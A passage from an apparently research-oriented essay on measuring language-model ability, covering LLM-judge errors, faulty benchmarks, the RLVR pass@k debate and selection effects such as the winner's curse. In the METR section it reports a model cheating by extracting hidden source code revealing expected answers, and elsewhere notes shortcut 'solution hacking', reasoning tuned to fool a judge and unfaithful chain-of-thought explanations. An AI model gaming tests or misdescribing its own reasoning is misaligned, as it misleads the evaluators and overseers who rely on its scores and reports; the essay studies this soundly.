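The judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen, with denominators of 0.09 and 0.38. Correcting both models with shared error rates therefore worsened an estimate that already put the wrong model ahead. Another method, PPI++, starts with each model's accuracy on a sample of its answers labelled by people, then adjusts that figure using the judge's scores on the rest. It put the right model ahead but overestimated the lead. Fiedler concludes that a researcher who finds a low denominator, or a large difference in it between models, should weaken her claim instead of looking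 for a more favourable estimator.

Randomly altering a model's numbers can change how often the grader misjudges its answers. The altered copies' wrong answers may be more garbled than the original's and easier to reject, or longer and easier to accept. The researcher therefore has to measure the grader's errors on outputs from both the original and the altered copies.

### Why overall agreement does not mean good choices

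A judge's scores can agree well with people's across a whole benchmark even if the judge can't tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. Yet researchers often justify a judge by reporting this overall agreement.

Suppose there are ten answers to each of 200 questions. Nine of the ten are right on each of the 100 easy questions, and one of the ten is right on each of the 100 hard ones. A judge that accepts every answer to an easy question and rejects every answer to a hard one agrees with the answer key on 90% of the 2,000 answers. The correlation between its verdicts and the key is 0.8, where 1 is perfect. Yet its verdicts only separate easy questions from hard ones, and don't identify the one right answer to any hard question.

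Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured this effect. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' replies. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. Landesberg then chose the answer with the highest judge score for each prompt and calculated

recovery = (quality of judge's choice − quality of random choice) / (quality of best choice − quality of random choice)

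The judge captured only 21.0% of the possible gain. It picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice among four answers with a single best one.

Most of the agreement came from differences between prompts, which accounted for 81% of the variation in the reference scores and 74% of the variation in the judge's. When Landesberg removed each prompt's average, the correlation fell to 0.27. The judge also used only about 20 different scores, so two answers to the same prompt tied 67% of the time.

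A correlation of 0.47 is fairly low for a judge. In 13 medical studies that *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews, correlations between judges and experts ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. Stronger judges choose better. On a smaller sample of prompts, GPT-5.2 had an overall correlation of 0.87 and captured 69.4% of the gain, although its correlation within prompts was still lower, at 0.70. The problem also appears when answers are either right or wrong. On 512 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, a judge with an overall correlation of 0.38 captured 30% of the gain.

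Asking the judge to compare answers directly doesn't always help. When Landesberg had GPT-5 choose between two answers instead of scoring each separately, recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. But when GPT-4.1-mini compared every pair among four answers, recovery was 12.3%, compared with 26.2% with separate scores.

A judge also looks better when the wrong answers used to test it are obviously wrong. Adding one deliberately bad answer per prompt raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at choosing among the original four. A researcher who checks a grader only on obviously wrong answers will underestimate how often it marks plausible wrong answers as correct.

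Correlation also fails to detect leniency. If a judge gives every answer two points more than a person would, its scores correlate perfectly with that person's, but it will accept too many answers at any fixed pass mark. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) therefore tested 54 judges both on correlation with people's scores and on whether they gave the same scores. Thirty-six reached a correlation of 0.80, but only 27 of them also passed the second test.

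### When the model was right the first time

The opposite error, rejecting a right answer, also produces unlocked answers. The question goes on the list of failures, and any later change that gets an answer accepted looks as if it uncovered hidden knowledge.

Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, but the grader rejects 10% of the right answers because of their form. The list of failures will contain 300 real ones and 70 questions the model answered correctly, which make up 19% of the list. If 50 altered copies vary the form of their answers enough, nearly all of those 70 will be unlocked, even though the model had already given the right answers. Gan and Isola's format corrections were of this kind.

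Faults in a benchmark can have the same effect. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 repairs to real software, each with tests that decide whether a model's repair works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems, which the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

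- In 35.5% of the problems, the tests demanded details that a working repair did not need. The tests for one repair imported a function named get_annotation, which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct repair without that name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description had not asked for. One problem described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests covered three.
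- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

About 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, are faulty, but they make up well over half of those that o3 often failed. Selecting the problems a model fails therefore also selects many of the faulty ones.

A model can pass a faulty test because it has seen the solution. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting, edit_only, that the description did not explicitly specify, and the model's written reasoning included the detail that a later version of the software had introduced it. Such a success shows that the model had information about the published repair, but it is poor evidence of skill at repairing software.

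Careful review reduces such faults but doesn't eliminate them. Three experts had independently checked every problem in SWE-bench Verified before its release in 2024. After the audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too.

Mathematics benchmarks have similar problems. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult problems written and checked by mathematicians for Epoch AI, a research organisation. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), an update in June 2026 corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12 others, 42% in total. The corrections raised models' scores but left their rankings broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch's announcements.

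An earlier correction shows even more clearly how a grader can create an apparent gain. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes a fault found in January 2026 in the grader for one problem. Epoch regraded the stored answers and found that five versions of OpenAI's models had already solved it. If someone had tried a new prompt at the same time as the grader was repaired, the prompt would have appeared to be the reason the models solved the problem.

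A wrong reference answer can be even more misleading, because a model that gives the right answer every time will be marked wrong every time. If one of 50 disturbed outputs happens to match the mistaken reference, the researcher will count that wrong answer as hidden knowledge. When a model keeps giving the same rejected answer, the researcher should check the reference before concluding that the model doesn't know the answer.

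### Deciding what counts as success

Sometimes graders agree about what a model did but disagree about whether it should count. METR (2026) faced this problem when it tried to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person would need.

The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon under three rules:

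| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. Discarding the cheating attempts was not a neutral compromise, because it left several long tasks with no data. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

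The researcher with 400 questions has to make smaller decisions of the same kind. An output may name two candidates, give the right answer and then retract it, or give the right year with the wrong month. If her agents can search files, an agent may have found the answer in one. She should write down how she will grade each case before she sees any results. If a reasonable person might choose another rule, she should report the total under both rules.

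### Checking the grader

The same grader, with the same settings and the same rule for extracting answers, must mark every condition, including the original answers that put questions on the list of failures. If a strict string match was used to compile the list and a lenient judge to mark the altered copies, some questions would count as unlocked only because the grader changed. Regrading the original answers with the final grader shows how many.

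The same grader can have different error rates in different conditions, as Fiedler's biology results show. For each condition, people should therefore label a random sample of outputs without seeing the grader's verdicts. When right answers are rare, nearly all of the sample will be wrong answers, which are needed to measure the false positive rate. The sample has to be large, because even if a grader accepts none of 300 independent wrong answers, its false positive rate could still be as high as 1% at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 wrong answers with none accepted. The same labels are useful for training a probe later, since grading errors would also corrupt its training data.

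Grading outputs against the reference answer to another question, as in the guessing baseline, is a first check that takes less work because it counts lucky matches and some grading errors together. However, it misses errors where the judge accepts a wrong answer because it resembles the right one. For example, a judge that confuses two politicians with the same surname will rarely make that mistake when the reference answer belongs to a different question.

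Checking the unlocked answers directly is better than relying on estimates. At the rates in the completed sum, the grader would accept about 400 of the 20,000 outputs, few enough for people to check every one. The checkers should not know which outputs came from altered copies or which ones the grader accepted, so the researcher can mix the accepted outputs with rejected ones and with outputs from the unchanged model, then shuffle them. The checkers should look up the answers independently as well as compare them with the key, and note any right answer that rests on invalid reasoning.

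She must check every accepted output for a question, since one may be wrong and another right. She must also regrade the comparison condition just as thoroughly, or she will remove errors from only one side. If her model knew nothing and both rates were 1%, blind regrading would reduce the expected total from 254 questions to about 158. The model would have guessed the right answer to each of those remaining questions.

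## Does one right answer in many attempts show ability?

Regrading would leave the researcher with questions that her model did answer correctly, some only once in 50 attempts. Researchers disagree about whether such a success shows ability, and this is central to a dispute about reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding right answers. Some hold that this training only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already produce. Others reply that many of the right answers a model gives before this training are lucky, and that the training improves its reasoning.

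The training at issue is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The model writes a group of solutions to each question, usually with written reasoning (a chain of thought) before the final answer. A program gives a solution 1 point if the final answer is right, or if the computer code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. The program doesn't look at the reasoning. In GRPO, a common version of the method, each solution then gets an advantage:

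advantage = (score − mean score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If one of eight solutions is right, it gets an advantage of about 2.6 and the others get about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing directly from that question.

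### Where the curves cross

Yang Yue, Zhiqi Chen and colleagues made the sceptical case in April 2025, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before RLVR (base models) and after it. For mathematics, they tested Llama 3.1 8B and several Qwen2.5 models on six benchmarks, ranging from school exercises to AIME 2024, a competition for strong American secondary-school students. They drew up to 128 or 1,024 solutions per question, depending on the benchmark.

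With one attempt, the trained models did better. The base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In a closer study of one 7-billion-parameter model, Yue and colleagues measured how coverage changed as training went on. They used 821 held-out olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH, and MATH500, an easier set:

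| Training steps | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

On Omni-MATH, accuracy with one attempt nearly tripled while coverage with 256 attempts fell by five points. The pattern is less clear on MATH500, where coverage rose slightly before it fell. In a comparison of six training algorithms, all produced slightly higher coverage than the base model on MATH500 at 256 attempts.

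An example with two questions shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each question on any attempt. Its average score is 5% with one attempt per question and 99.4% with a hundred. If training raises the chance to 60% on one question and lowers it to zero on the other, the averages become 30% and 50%, so the trained model does better with one attempt but worse with a hundred.

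Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model can already produce all the reasoning that the trained model uses, and that training narrows the range of problems it can solve. Their evidence is partly the overlap between the questions each model solved. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 questions at least once, and the trained model solved 19, all of them among the base model's 23. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and a program that picked such numbers at random would be expected to solve about 19 of the 30 questions in 1,024 attempts at each. Real models tend to repeat the same wrong answers, so they would guess correctly less often, but luck could still account for several of these successes.

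They also measured how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions, using perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log P(token t | question and earlier tokens))

Here T is the number of tokens in the solution. Perplexity is low when the model gives each token a high probability on average. The base model gave the trained model's solutions low perplexity, similar to that of its own more typical solutions. But an average over many tokens can hide one unlikely step. If a 1,000-token solution depends on a single token that the base model would choose once in a thousand attempts, the perplexity is only 0.7% higher than if the model always chose that token. The test also covered only two AIME questions, with 16 solutions per question from each model.

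### Reading the reasoning by hand

Lucky answers, like grading errors, matter most on questions that the model rarely gets right. Suppose that sound reasoning always leads to the right answer, and that any other attempt has a 1% chance of reaching it by luck:

| Attempts with sound reasoning | Right answers that rest on sound reasoning |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 9% |

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) examined 50 right answers to school mathematics questions and found that only one came from incorrect reasoning. An early model gave these answers in normal use, with no search through hundreds of attempts, so the result is little evidence about right answers that appear only rarely.

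Yue and colleagues looked in the right place, at questions that a model solved in more than 0% but fewer than 5% of its attempts. They read every solution with a right final answer and counted the questions that had at least one sound solution:

| Questions | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| AIME 2024, easily guessed questions removed | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
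| Mathematics with images | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

To find AIME questions that were easy to guess, they had the base model answer without any reasoning. They removed a question if these answers were sometimes right, but less than 5% of the time, which left 18 of the 30. They also set aside one AIME question that the base model had solved, because the model's reasoning skipped steps and they could not decide whether it was sound.

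The check shows that base models sometimes reach the right answer by sound reasoning on questions they nearly always fail, which is evidence of ability. But on the hard competition questions, the base and trained models differ by only one question, which is too little to show that the base model reasons soundly about a wider range of problems than the trained one.

One of the solutions printed as correct shows how hard such judgements are. The question describes a town of 900 people and asks how many own all four of certain items. After two failed attempts, the model sets up the right equation. It adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then works out 437 + 2 × 234 as 805 instead of 905. Both results are 100 too low, so the errors cancel when the model subtracts one from the other, and it reaches the right answer, 73. A teacher might give most of the marks for the method,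 but a strict reader would reject the solution.

### Counting only sound reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues argued in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (June 2025) that the crossing curves reflect a faulty measure. They proposed CoT-Pass@K, which is estimated in the same way as pass@k but counts an attempt as a success only if both the final answer and the reasoning are correct. If 10 of 1,024 attempts reach the right answer but only 2 of those use sound reasoning, the estimated chance of at least one success in 100 attempts falls from 64% to 19%.

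They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by RLVR on about 17,000 mathematics problems. The base model caught up when measured by ordinary pass@k, as before. The trained model stayed clearly ahead when measured by CoT-Pass@K on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The gap was largest on AIME 2025, whose questions appeared after the base model's training data ended. It was much less clear on MATH500 and on AMC23, another competition set. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, which they attribute to its training only on mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

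The base model reached some right answers through plainly invalid reasoning. On a question about a rhombus, a four-sided figure with equal sides, it assumed the figure was a square, put the crossing point of the diagonals in the wrong place, and still reached the right answer, 480. Another question asks for the probability that a randomly coloured octagon can be rotated so that every blue corner lands where a red one had been. The solution has to count the suitable colourings with two, three and four blue corners. The model's counts were 20, 40 and 46, while the correct ones are 28, 56 and 22. Both sets add up to 106, so the final answer was right.

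Such an exact coincidence might mean that the model remembered the published answer and wrote reasoning to fit it. A third case looks even more like recall: the model set up a calculation, skipped it with the words "After calculating the values", and gave the right result. If the model was recalling the answer, it may not have known how to derive it. But these solutions were selected from a very large number of attempts, and enough attempts will produce some remarkable coincidences by chance.

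Wen and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that rewarding right answers improves reasoning. Let α be the chance that sound reasoning leads to a right answer, β the chance that flawed reasoning does, and p the share of attempts with sound reasoning. For a large group of solutions whose scores have standard deviation σ, the average advantages are

sound reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ
flawed reasoning: −p(α − β) / σ

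If α is 0.9, β is 0.1 and p is 0.2, these come to about 1.46 and −0.36. Training therefore favours sound reasoning even though the reward depends only on the final answer. The argument requires α to be greater than β, which may not be true if a model has a mistaken belief that happens to give right answers. It also requires p to be above zero, because training cannot reward sound reasoning that the model never produces. The argument explains how rare sound reasoning becomes common, but it doesn't show that training creates reasoning that was absent before, so Yue and colleagues could accept it.

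### How far to trust the judge of reasoning

The results on AIME depend on a judge, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model that specialises in reasoning. Wen and colleagues gave it the problem and the solution, but not the reference answer, and told it to look for calculation, logical and conceptual errors and missing steps, then answer yes or no. They ran it three times on each solution and reported results under three rules, which required at least one, most or all of the verdicts to be favourable. Like repeated grading of answers, repeated judging reduces random errors but not errors that the judge makes every time.

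In the version they published in 2026, Wen and colleagues report that they also checked some verdicts by hand, in cases where the model had a few right answers to a question but the judge accepted none of the reasoning behind them. This check can reveal sound solutions that the judge wrongly rejected, but not how often it accepted flawed ones.

Strictness is the larger worry because it lowers the base model's score more, even if the judge treats both models alike. Suppose the judge rejects half of all sound solutions. If the base model has only two sound solutions among its 1,024 attempts at a question, there is a 25% chance that the judge rejects both and the question counts as unsolved. If the trained model has 200, some will almost certainly pass. The judge may also penalise a model that writes short solutions, because its instructions count missing steps as errors. Requiring only one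 favourable verdict out of three reduces these problems but does not remove them.

Training may also have taught the model to write reasoning that convinces this particular judge without being sounder, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. But after 400 training steps, on training questions that the model almost always answered correctly, the judge still accepted the reasoning behind only about 70% of the right answers to a typical question.

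Another piece of their evidence depends less on the judge. They trained fresh copies of the base model to imitate solutions from different stages of RLVR, then tested the copies on AIME. Copies trained on solutions from later stages did better, and those trained on the final model's solutions almost matched its single-attempt accuracy. This was true even when the judge had marked the solutions as flawed, so RLVR had improved something in them that the judge didn't detect. The test doesn't show that the base model could never have written such solutions itself.

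A judge that reads only the text can't be sure how a model reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an experiment in which a Claude model added 36 and 59. Its internal computation partly used a kind of lookup table for sums of roughly that size, but when asked, it described the school method of carrying digits. A judge would have found nothing wrong with that description. A model can also write flawed reasoning but reach the right answer in another way.

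A model may repeatedly reach the right answer to a problem through flawed reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for clearly illogical steps in solutions that reached the right answer to hard mathematics problems. When models reattempted the problems where such steps had appeared, 65% of the new solutions contained illogical steps, compared with 18.8% overall. Something about these problems made models likely to reach the right answer by a faulty route.

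CoT-Pass@K therefore gives good reason to think that ordinary pass@k overstates how well base models reason about AIME questions, but by how much is uncertain without the judge's error rates for each model.

### Coding, where lucky answers are rare

The two groups also reached different results on coding tasks, even though a program that passes a good set of tests is very unlikely to be a lucky guess. Yue and colleagues found the same crossing pattern on three coding benchmarks. For one stretch of LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming-contest problems, they report that the model solved 23 problems before RLVR and 20 after it. It solved 19 of the problems both times, four only before RLVR and one only after.

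Wen and colleagues used six versions of LiveCodeBench, with up to 1,024 attempts, to compare AceReason-Nemotron-7B with the model it was trained from. The trained model had clearly higher coverage on most versions. A second trained model, Skywork-OR1-7B, also kept its lead on the latest version. At high numbers of attempts, that lead came entirely from medium and hard problems. In mathematics, however, a related Skywork model had no clear advantage over its starting model at high numbers of attempts, even when measured by CoT-Pass@K.

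Luck cannot easily explain either set of coding results, although wrong programs do sometimes pass test suites. The two sets of results came from different models, training data and lengths of training. RLVR probably raises coverage in some cases and lowers it in others. The AceReason and Skywork results don't fit the claim that RLVR can never extend what a model can solve.

### Which successes does training lose?

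In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, a workshop paper from July 2026, Todd Zhou proposed an explanation for the losses. It concerns questions that the base model solves between roughly 0.2% and 10% of the time, which is rare but often enough for 256 attempts to have a fair chance of including a right answer. If a model solves a question 1% of the time, a group of eight solutions contains no right one in 92% of cases, and the question then provides no direct training signal. Meanwhile, training on other questions makes the model more confident in its usual answers, including its wrong ones. The model may stop producing the rare right answer before training has rewarded it often enough.

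Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO in three separate runs. Average coverage of Omni-MATH at 256 attempts was 68.3%, compared with 69.1% for the base model, a difference well within chance variation for three runs. In a separate set of 3,000 questions, coverage of the rarely solved ones fell by 39 points. When Zhou changed the training to keep the model close to its original behaviour on questions it had failed in a few trial attempts, Omni-MATH coverage rose to 73.0%, above the base model's.

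The study needs independent confirmation. Its figures for the base model, and for its first training run at 1 and 256 attempts, match the table from Yue and colleagues to the decimal, although Zhou describes a longer training run with larger batches. Its tables also give inconsistent counts of lost questions. One reports an average of 201 lost in the whole set of 3,000, while another reports 654 lost among the rarely solved questions alone.

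Even if the explanation is right, we can't tell from Zhou's scores what the model lost, because they depend only on final answers. Lucky answers make up the largest share of successes on rarely solved questions, so a model that stops guessing will lose coverage on those questions without losing any ability to reason.

### Right answers by the wrong method

The problem also affects first attempts, including those of much stronger models. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for solution hacking, their term for reaching the right answer by a shortcut that replaces the reasoning a question was meant to test. A model might, for example, guess a formula from memory and check only that it fits one of the conditions. They collected 3,528 solutions by eleven models to difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They classed 8.2% of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's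 right answers as hacks, the lowest share of any model, and 44.1% of GPT-4.1's, the highest. GPT-4.1 is an older model that they included as a deliberately weak reference, and the highest share among the other ten was 28.8%.

These figures also come from model judges, but Ren and colleagues did measure the judges' errors. Specialists with doctorates labelled 300 solutions. The judges missed 39% of the hacks the specialists identified and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. Ren and colleagues call their figures lower bounds because the missed hacks outnumbered the false alarms. But about a third of the solutions in that sample were hacks. At the same error rates, the judges would overcount hacks whenever the true share was below about 30%. The standard correction for these errors would reduce Gemini's figure to zero and raise GPT-4.1's to about 62%.

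Those corrected figures are not reliable either, because the error rates evidently vary with difficulty. On easy problems the judges flagged only 2.2% of solutions, so they cannot have been wrongly flagging 17% there. The voting rule also differed between models. Most solutions had three judges, and two votes were enough to flag a solution. Gemini was one of the judges and did not vote on its own solutions, so both other judges had to agree to flag one, which makes a low figure for Gemini more likely. The reported range is good evidence that shortcuts are common among right answers to hard questions, but it is a poor basis for ranking models.

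What counts as a shortcut also matters. One problem was to find six consecutive prime numbers whose product was a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers, and multiplied groups of primes until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because it avoids the intended derivation. Yet a whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so the match proves that the answer is correct. The solution therefore shows that the model can solve the problem, though not that it has the skill the question was written to test.

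They also tested prompts that forbid shortcuts and let the model say that it cannot solve a problem rigorously. On a set of hard problems, the strictest prompt lowered accuracy from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the model declined to answer 22.5% of the time. The share of problems with right answers and acceptable reasoning fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%, so most of the lost score had come from shortcuts. On competition mathematics, one of the prompts raised that share from 51.9% to 56.2%. Some models had apparently taken shortcuts on problems they could solve properly, so taking a shortcut doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability.

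### When many attempts are the right test

The objections so far concern what a rare success shows about a model's reasoning. For many practical purposes, the source of a right answer doesn't matter, as long as the user can tell that the answer is right. Suppose a model writes a working repair for a software fault in 1% of its attempts, and reliable tests can identify the repairs that work. The user needs 100 attempts on average, and about 300 for a 95% chance of success. If computing time is cheap, the model is a useful tool, and its single-attempt accuracy of 1% understates its usefulness. The same applies to mathematical proofs in a formal language that a computer can check. Best-of-N is then a sensible way to use the model, with the verifier choosing which output to keep.

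This is also why a loss of coverage can matter even when accuracy improves. Zhou points out that repeated attempts help most on questions the model rarely solves, since they add little where it is usually right and nothing where it is never right. A company that runs its model with a verifier might reasonably prefer the base model.

Safety testers have another reason to count rare successes. If a model gives dangerous assistance in 0.1% of attempts, a user who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting it at least once. An evaluation based on a few attempts would probably miss it. To estimate the most that a determined user could obtain, testers should allow as many attempts as that user could make.

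Testers also have to consider whether the user could recognise a success. Someone trying to break into a computer finds out at once whether an attack has worked, but someone with 1,000 different recipes for a chemical, only one of them right, may have no safe way to tell which it is. Choosing one at random would succeed 0.1% of the time. Testers also need a comparison without the model. A program that tries every combination will open a four-digit lock in at most 10,000 attempts, so a model that needs that many is no better than the program.

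A single total of solved problems can hide how much searching it took. In FrontierMath Erdős, announced in September 2026, Epoch AI therefore counts the problems that models solve within a fixed budget separately from those solved across all attempts. Users can take the first figure as a guide to what to expect within that budget, while the second covers everything models have solved so far, however long it took.

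### Producing, recognising and giving an answer reliably

Much of the disagreement comes from using the word "ability" for three different things. A model can produce the right answer if that answer appears among its attempts more often than guessing would explain. It can recognise the right answer if it picks it from a set of candidates without the answer key. It can give the right answer reliably if most of its attempts are right.

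Once corrected for lucky guesses, pass@k measures whether a model can produce a right answer, not how reliably it does so. In the study by Yue and colleagues, the base model produced at least one right answer in 256 attempts for 69.1% of the Omni-MATH problems, but a single attempt was right only 10.2% of the time. Training more than doubled the single-attempt success rate, a real gain for anyone who asks each question once, but slightly lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts.

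A model can produce a right answer that then goes unrecognised, as happened when Brown and colleagues tried to pick out Llama's right answers to MATH problems without the answer key. A model can also recognise faults in what it has just produced. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, the strongest models graded their own solutions and classed steps they had written as clearly illogical.

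A model that rarely produces a right answer can still succeed reliably if it can recognise one among its attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of being right. If the model makes 50 attempts and always picks a right answer when there is one, it will succeed 92% of the time. If it picks at random, it will succeed 5% of the time, the same as with a single attempt.

The researcher's 240 unlocked questions are at most evidence of production, since she used her answer key to identify the right answers. She could test recognition by giving the unchanged model the different answers to each question in random order, without the key, and comparing its choices with random ones. To test reliability, she would have to ask each question again and count how often the model was right. A model might well pass the recognition test but fail the reliability test, in which case it would have information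 that its ordinary answers do not show.

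## Did the method lead the model to the answer, or pick the answer from many?

For each question, the researcher used her answer key to pick the right answer from 50 outputs. Other experiments use the key less often, or only to grade the final answers. A high score means something different in each case.

### Three ways to use the answer key

| What the researcher does | Choices made with the key | What a high score shows |
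|---|---|---|
| Picks an output for each question | One per question | Right outputs were somewhere among the attempts |
| Picks one prompt, setting or altered model on some questions and tests it on others | One per task | The pick also works on new questions of that kind |
| Follows a procedure fixed in advance | None | The model gives right answers under that procedure without help from the key |

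Picking an output for each question is pure selection. If the researcher instead chose a prompt on 200 of her questions and used it unchanged on the other 200, the results could give evidence that the prompt leads the model to the answer. But it would still be unclear whether the prompt brings out knowledge or teaches the model something simple that both sets of questions share, such as the required format or the most common answer.

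She could also take the most common of 50 sampled answers to each question, with the number of samples and the temperature fixed beforehand. If these answers are right more often than the greedy ones, the improvement did not come from using the answer key to choose among samples. A fixed procedure can still add outside information, for example through a hint in the prompt, so she has to check for that too.

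### Where selection hides

Selection is easy to overlook because it often looks like ordinary tuning. It can enter through any of these:

- Prompts: a researcher keeps the wording that scored best.
- Personas: she tells the model to answer as a chemist, a teacher or a quiz champion, and reports the most successful role.
- Seeds: she repeats an experiment with different starting numbers for the computer's random choices and reports the best run.
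- Layers: a model computes its output in a series of stages called layers, and she tries her intervention at each one.
- Steering strengths: steering adds a fixed list of numbers, called a vector, to the model's internal state, and she tries several multiples of it.
- Checkpoints: she tests copies of the model saved at different points in training and keeps the best.

Five prompts, four personas, 32 layers and eight strengths give 5,120 combinations. Even a researcher who tunes one setting at a time runs 49 trials.

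Seeds differ from the other items on this list because, in ordinary sampling, choosing a high-scoring one cannot help on new questions. A seed that did well on 200 questions produces unrelated random draws on the next 200. Dufour and colleagues proved more generally that if a variant's score on the selection questions is independent of its answer to a new question, a vote among the best-scoring variants is no better than a vote among unselected variants. Selection can improve results on new questions only if something about the variant persists, such as a prompt or a change to the model's weights (the numbers set during training).

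Hidden selection can also raise the comparison method's score. Dufour and colleagues fixed the temperature of their plain-voting baseline at 0.7. They calculate that choosing the temperature that scored best on the test questions would have raised the baseline by up to 4.0 percentage points on their strongest model and by up to 16.9 on weaker ones. A researcher who tunes her own method on the test questions, but not the baseline, could report an advantage of that size even if her method is no better.

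### How much a choice can tell

Choosing among N options conveys at most log₂ N bits of information, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Picking one of 50 outputs conveys at most 5.6 bits, and picking one of 5,000 at most 12.3. A four-digit number contains 13.3 bits. If a model produces 5,000 different four-digit numbers, the right one is among them half the time, and picking it out supplies the whole answer.

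When the researcher chooses an output separately for each question, the information from her choices adds up. Choosing one of 50 outputs for each of 400 questions could convey about 2,260 bits. If each question has 100 equally likely answers, the 400 correct answers contain about 2,660 bits, so most of that information could have come from her choices.

Picking one altered copy of a model for a whole task cannot supply the answers to hundreds of unrelated questions. Suppose 5,000 copies all guess at random among 100 possible answers to each of 200 questions. For any single question, some copy almost certainly guessed right, so a researcher who knows the answer can pick a copy that gives it. But an average copy gets only two of the 200 questions right, and if she uses the correct answers to pick the copy with the best score, it will typically have about nine right, or 4.5%. On 200 new questions,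 that copy will get about two right.

The limit is looser for methods that keep several variants. Choosing 50 copies out of 5,000 could convey about 400 bits. Even a few bits can change many answers if those answers have something in common. If a third of all questions have the same answer, a model selected to give that answer every time will score 33% on new questions. Identifying the most common of ten possible answers takes only 3.3 bits. A good score on held-out questions therefore rules out the transfer of individual answers, but the selection may still have conveyed one useful fact about all the questions.

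### The winner's curse

A single choice can also make a method look much better than it is. Suppose 1,000 variants each have a 60% chance of answering any question correctly, and the researcher scores them on 200 questions. If their errors are independent, a variant's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) = 3.46 percentage points

The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The best variant will therefore score about 71%, which is 11 points too high, although all the variants are equally good. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It grows slowly with the number of variants and shrinks with the number of questions:

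| Variants compared | Overstatement with 50 questions | With 200 questions | With 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7 points | 5.3 | 2.4 |
| 50 | 15.6 | 7.8 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 22.5 | 11.2 | 5.0 |
| 5,000 | 25.5 | 12.7 | 5.7 |

Variants of one model usually share many of their errors, which reduces the effect. If every variant gets 100 of the 200 questions right and 60 wrong, and has an even chance on each of the other 40, the average is still 60%, but the best of 1,000 appears only about 5 points more accurate than it is.

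Real variants also differ in quality, so the winner may be better than average, though by less than it appears. Suppose the variants' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 2 points. Combined with the 3.46 points of chance variation, this gives their scores a standard deviation of 4 points. The best of 1,000 will then score about 13 points above average, but its true accuracy will be only about 3 points above average.

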